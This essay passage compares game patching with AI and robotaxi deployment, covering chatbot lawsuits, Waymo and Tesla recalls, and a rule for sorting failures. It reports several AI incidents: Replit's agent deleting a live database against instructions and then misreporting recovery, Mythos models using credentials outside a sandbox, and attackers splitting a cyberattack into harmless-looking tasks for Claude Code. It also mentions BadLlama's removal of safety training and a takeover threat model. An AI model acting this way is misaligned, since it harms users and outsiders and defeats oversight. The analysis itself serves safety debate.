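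Giving users a clearer choice about whether their conversations can be used would be fairer to them but could make the data less representative. OpenAI's replay tests leave out everyone who refuses. If people with more sensitive problems refuse more often, the tests will contain too few of the conversations in which sycophancy matters most. The alpha test that OpenAI promised would use informed volunteers, but studios have found with their betas that volunteers differ from other users.

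People who agree to monitoring also can't foresee everyone who may later see their data. In November 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other publishers who were suing it over copyright. Companies can reduce this risk by deleting conversations sooner, but they may then be unable to investigate a fault discovered years later. CCP investigated such a fault in EVE's reactors by restoring old databases.

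## Where the comparison fails when AI causes harm outside the product

CCP could destroy the faulty reactors in EVE Online, and Blizzard could restore the accounts of players who had copied gold, because most of the damage was on the companies' own servers. An AI model's mistakes often do damage in places its developer doesn't control, such as a user's life, a public road or another company's computers.

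### Harm that no backup can undo

A studio can restore a game from saved data, but a person's death can't be reversed. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the companion chatbot service Character.AI, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The company and its co-defendants, including Google, argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app wasn't legally a product.

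In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims go ahead, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), an app maker's summary of court records. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as an alleged lack of age checks. She wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. These rulings allowed the case to continue but didn't decide what had caused the boy's death. The parties later settled, and in October 2026 the plaintiffs permanently withdrew the case.

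Other families have made similar allegations against OpenAI. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, one mother says ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October. The courts have hardly begun to examine the evidence, so this doesn't clear the companies.

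Blizzard could count the extra gold, but telemetry is unlikely to show whether a chatbot caused a suicide. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would die by suicide even without the chatbot, and nobody can count how many.

With so many users, even a small error rate is dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If one in 1,000 of them got a harmful reply, that would be 1,200 people a week.

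### People who never agreed to take part

Corrupted Blood affected only people who had chosen to play World of Warcraft, but the lawsuits against OpenAI concern people killed in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whether or not they had used ChatGPT. Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. Thirty people sued OpenAI in September, in addition to seven suits from victims' families.

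Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting allege that OpenAI knew from the attacker's messages that she was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In a separate case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence, which she disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

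Deciding when to warn the police is hard because very few users are planning an attack. If ten users out of a billion are, a filter that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Reporting every flagged user would expose all those innocent people to the police. Human reviewers can narrow the list. But the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI already knew about this attacker, and if it did, the filter's false alarms would be a poor excuse for not warning the police.

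### Attackers with much to gain

Some of EVE's exploiters sold their gains for real money, but the value of a game's economy limits what people can earn from an exploit. An AI model can help someone attack targets worth far more.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers pretended to work for a security company and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which didn't name the targets.

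Unlike most speedrunners, a spy agency wants to keep its methods secret, and it can pay skilled staff to spend months searching for exploits. Developers therefore can't count on the public to reveal the most dangerous ones.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can run the model. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete the ones people had already downloaded.

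The developer of a downloaded model can't use the usual live-operations tools, which are disabling a feature, banning a user or installing a hotfix. Faults in the 1985 Super Mario Bros. cartridges can't be fixed either, but a player who walks through a wall in the game doesn't hurt anyone.

People can also remove safeguards from model weights they hold. *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper, describes removing the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Releasing a safer successor wouldn't help, because anyone who preferred the altered version could keep it.

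Publishing a model's weights also helps testers. Angell and colleagues' faster way of estimating rare failures requires access to the weights, and outside researchers can return to exactly the same model for years, as speedrunners do with a game. That is a good reason to publish models that can't do much damage. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to judge the danger correctly before release, because it couldn't take the weights back afterwards.

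### Agents that act on outside systems

An AI agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing. The agent also generated an incorrect message that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin recovered it, and Replit promised to separate test databases from live ones.

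Lemkin had a backup and had chosen to use the agent, but the people whom Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack during AISI's cybersecurity test in July 2026 had no connection with the test. Testing an agent that has access to real systems can cause outside harm even before release.

### Games can do outside harm, and many AI faults are minor

In December 2021, people found they could take over some Minecraft servers by typing a single line into the game's chat. The fault was in Log4j, a free component that records events in a program. When a vulnerable server recorded a specially written message, Log4j could fetch and run code from an address in it. Minecraft's developer, Mojang, quickly released a fixed version, but people who ran their own servers had to install it themselves.

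A huge amount of business and government software used the same component. In 2022, the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer. Minecraft players were among the first people exposed to the fault, though the game didn't cause it. Mojang's problem was much like that of an AI developer that has published its model's weights.

A game can hurt outsiders even when it works as intended. In *Death by Pokémon GO*, the economists Mara Faccio and John McConnell studied road accidents in one Indiana county after the phone game's 2016 release. Crashes rose disproportionately near the real places where players collected items, and they estimated that the game had led to two additional deaths in 148 days. Two deaths are too few for a precise estimate, but the rise in crashes suggests that some people were playing while driving.

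Many AI faults do little harm. When Tencent's game coach recommends the wrong character, a player may lose a battle. Calculator hacking, the most common misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's replay study, probably wastes a little computing time. Most people who received flattery from the withdrawn GPT-4o update were presumably unharmed. The harm a fault does therefore depends more on where it takes effect than on whether the product is a game or an AI model.

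### Tesla's beta test on public roads

Companies now update cars from field data much as studios update games. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance feature, could steer, brake and accelerate on city streets, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. Owners accepted this responsibility before using the feature, but pedestrians and other drivers did not.

On 25 January 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla to file a recall over four kinds of behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the feature could break traffic laws or customs in these situations:

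- driving through some intersections when the light had been yellow for a while
- stopping at some stop signs, particularly when nobody else was around
- adjusting speed where the limit changed
- going straight on from some lanes reserved for turning

Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled 362,758 vehicles. It knew of 18 possibly related warranty claims and no injuries or deaths. The small number of claims is weak evidence of safety, because drivers who corrected the car in time may not have filed a claim.

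Tesla carried out the recall through a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. It began sending out the update on 6 March, 40 days after NHTSA's request, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. The update changed how cars left turning lanes and removed an option to set a fixed offset from the speed limit. Tesla also reminded drivers that they were still responsible for the car. The recall didn't end complaints about traffic violations. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the feature had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

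### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to correct a mistake. Their software had long included a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software could treat a robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and send the car on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Game developers complain of similar conflicts between features.

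NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the repair. Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September. Engineers noticed that such cases were increasing, and Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a hotfix. It installed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. There had been no collisions, but police had issued 12 citations.

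Waymo responded well by live-operations standards, finding the cause and updating every affected vehicle within eight weeks of the first known case. But its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* (2025), so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time.

The repair may also have been incomplete. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents afterwards, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents under review had happened after the update,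 according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The repair may still have reduced incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the repair and the review. If the repair cut monthly incidents by 80%, the next 12 months would still have as many incidents as 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 months at the old rate, more than the two months before the repair. To judge the repair properly, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the repair.

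### Waymo's construction-zone repairs

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

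The clusters show one way software differs from human drivers. If one driver misreads a row of cones, the next may read it correctly, but cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Their failures therefore aren't independent, and a rare failure can affect many cars within hours.

In the autumn, three more Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred the company's cars from freeways from 11 November because of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo noted that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also took its cars off freeways in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).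 By the end of November, it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### What field data improved and who bore the risk

Both companies used the recalls to improve their software, but people who gained nothing from it shared the risk.

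| Recall | What the update improved | Who bore the risk before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2023 | Behaviour at yellow lights, stop signs, changes of speed limit and turning lanes | Drivers who had accepted the terms, their passengers and everyone nearby |
| Waymo, school buses | Staying stopped until the bus's signals were off | Children getting on and off buses |
| Waymo, construction zones, June 2026 | Recognising closures and slowing down inside them | Road workers, passengers and other drivers |

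Waymo had also recalled its software in May 2026 because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that every affected car had received an interim fix. Limiting a product while engineers work on a lasting repair is much like disabling a game's auction house, but a car that drives into floodwater can drown people.

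The best argument for Waymo's approach is that human drivers hurt people too. Its chief safety officer told Axios that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If the company's figure is right, keeping the cars off the road until they were faultless could have led to more injuries overall. But cars with a low average injury rate can still pose a particular danger around school buses, and the people exposed to that danger may not be the ones who benefit from the low average.

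Even a car that is safer on average can hit someone. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child's injuries were minor, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026). The agency opened an investigation, but that doesn't establish that the software was at fault. A human driver might have hit the child too, but the child had no part in the decision to run driverless cars there.

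### The dispute over learning through release

In a 2023 passage quoted by Willison, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that "early and frequent contact with reality" is one way to catch mistaken predictions about AI. He suggested releasing successive checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. Each would be only slightly better than the last, so developers could discover problems gradually, without infrequent big jumps.

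Releasing a model does teach developers things they can't learn in a laboratory. Microsoft learned from real use that people held very long conversations with Bing. OpenAI's replay tests also depend on earlier releases, which supply the real conversations to replay. Releasing changes in small steps makes it easier to trace a new fault to a particular update, as Waymo's engineers did with the school buses.

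A small update can cause a large change in behaviour. Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, changed a prediction method and had no obvious connection to passing school buses. Frequent releases would reveal such a fault sooner, but they could also create more opportunities for one to appear.

A more fundamental objection is that some failures would leave nobody to learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people learn to control it, argued in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that humanity would have to succeed on its first critical try. Experience with weaker systems might not prepare developers for a system that can win a conflict with them. This argument will be less persuasive to people who think such a system is unlikely, or that its weaker predecessors will fail in similar ways.

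Early release can also put pressure on competitors. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, wrote that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting". They contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. Gradual releases may help a developer learn more safely but also push its competitors to release less gradually.

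The vehicle cases support part of Brockman's argument. Field data helped Waymo find faults, but it didn't guarantee that the repairs would last, and the people at risk never chose to take part. Learning through release makes most sense when early failures are mild and easy to notice. When a failure can kill, the developer needs strong evidence of safety before release and a way to limit exposure while it learns.

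### Safeguards and restricted access

Developers now combine testing with gradual release. According to Paoletto, Waymo enters new cities after closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Anthropic also varies access depending on the customer.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement. Having two products makes sense because the same request for help finding a security flaw could come from a hospital's defenders or from someone who wants to attack the hospital.

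Restricted access reduces the number of people who could misuse a capability and makes it easier to trace them. Bans also work better when a customer can't return the next day with a new email address. But vetting can exclude small organisations that need the capability, and an attacker could steal an approved customer's login.

Vetting customers also does little to prevent a model's own mistakes. In November, Help Net Security reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model's actions. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Even with this big improvement, an honest customer could still give the model a harmless task and get a harmful action.

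Like the results from Artifact's expert testers, a year without incidents among invited security professionals would be fairly weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had access.

### What AI developers must report

Game studios choose what to put in their patch notes, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

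The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, such as a weapon that could kill more than 50 people, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

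New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

A shorter deadline helps only after a developer has recognised the incident. CCP received three reports of the EVE reactor exploit before anyone understood them, and a 72-hour rule would probably not have changed that. A single death after months of chatbot conversations would probably also fall outside California's four categories, even if a court later held the company responsible.

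The public also learns less under these laws than from vehicle recalls. Anyone can read when Waymo saw the first school-bus incident, what caused the fault and when the company repaired it. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. This protects details that attackers could use, but makes it harder for other developers to learn from a specific mistake.

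### A rule for sorting failures

Developers can't find every fault before release, so they need to decide which ones they can leave for users to find. None of the sources proposes the following rule. It is an argument from the cases above, and it asks four questions about the worst plausible result of a fault:

1. **Severity:** Could one failure kill or seriously injure someone, or ruin them financially?
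2. **Reversibility:** Could the operator return the affected people, and not only the software, to roughly where they were?
3. **Detectability:** Would the operator notice before the harm became widespread?
4. **Consent:** Did everyone at risk knowingly agree to it?

If a failure could be severe and irreversible, the developer should have evidence before release that it is rare enough, or should block the use that could cause it. Good detection after release isn't a substitute, because the first detected case may be a death. If the failure could harm people who never agreed to the risk, the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide what "rare enough" means.

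If the harm is mild or reversible but hard to notice, the developer should build a way to measure it before releasing in stages. If the harm could affect outsiders, the developer should also limit the release to people who have agreed to the risk, or arrange to compensate outsiders for their losses. Faults that pass all four questions can wait for a patch. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, a developer should assume any fault in them is permanent.

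A rough formula helps with the first decision:

irreversible harms before repair = p × m × T × u

Here p is the chance of failure per use, m is the number of uses per day, T is the number of days until the repair is complete, and u is the chance that a failure causes irreversible harm. If n realistic tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper limit for p. The table applies the four questions to three faults.

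| | Chatbot garbles a table | Agent deletes a customer's database | Robotaxi passes a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe? | No | Possibly, for a small company | Yes |
| Reversible? | Yes | Only with a working backup | No, if it hits a child |
| Detectable? | Yes, users can see it | Yes, almost at once | Mostly, through field monitoring |
| Consent? | Yes | From the company, but not from its own customers | No |

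Suppose the chatbot garbles tables in one of every 1,000 replies and writes 100 million replies a day. That makes 100,000 bad replies a day, but u is practically zero because users can see the problem and ask again. The developer can release the model and fix the fault in the next update.

Suppose the agent deletes a live database in one of every 100,000 tasks, performs a million tasks a day and goes unfixed for five days. It deletes 50 databases, and if 30% of the affected companies have no working backup, 15 lose their data permanently. The developer shouldn't release this agent with full access, but it can make the agent's mistakes reversible by having it work on a copy until a person approves the result. A staged release would then be reasonable.

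Suppose the robotaxi company simulates 3,000 realistic encounters with stopped buses and sees no violations. The upper limit for p is then one in 1,000. If the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a day and a repair takes 56 days, as Waymo's did from the first known case, the test result is compatible with up to 56 violations before the repair. If one violation in 1,000 hits a child, 56 violations carry about a 5% chance of at least one such collision.

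That is too high for a company to accept on behalf of children who had no say. The company could run 100 times as many simulated encounters. If none of them produced a violation, the upper limit on the chance of a collision would fall to about 0.06%. Until then, it could keep its cars away from schools when buses are running, as Austin's school district wanted. After a repair, the cars should return to those streets only once the new version has passed the same test.
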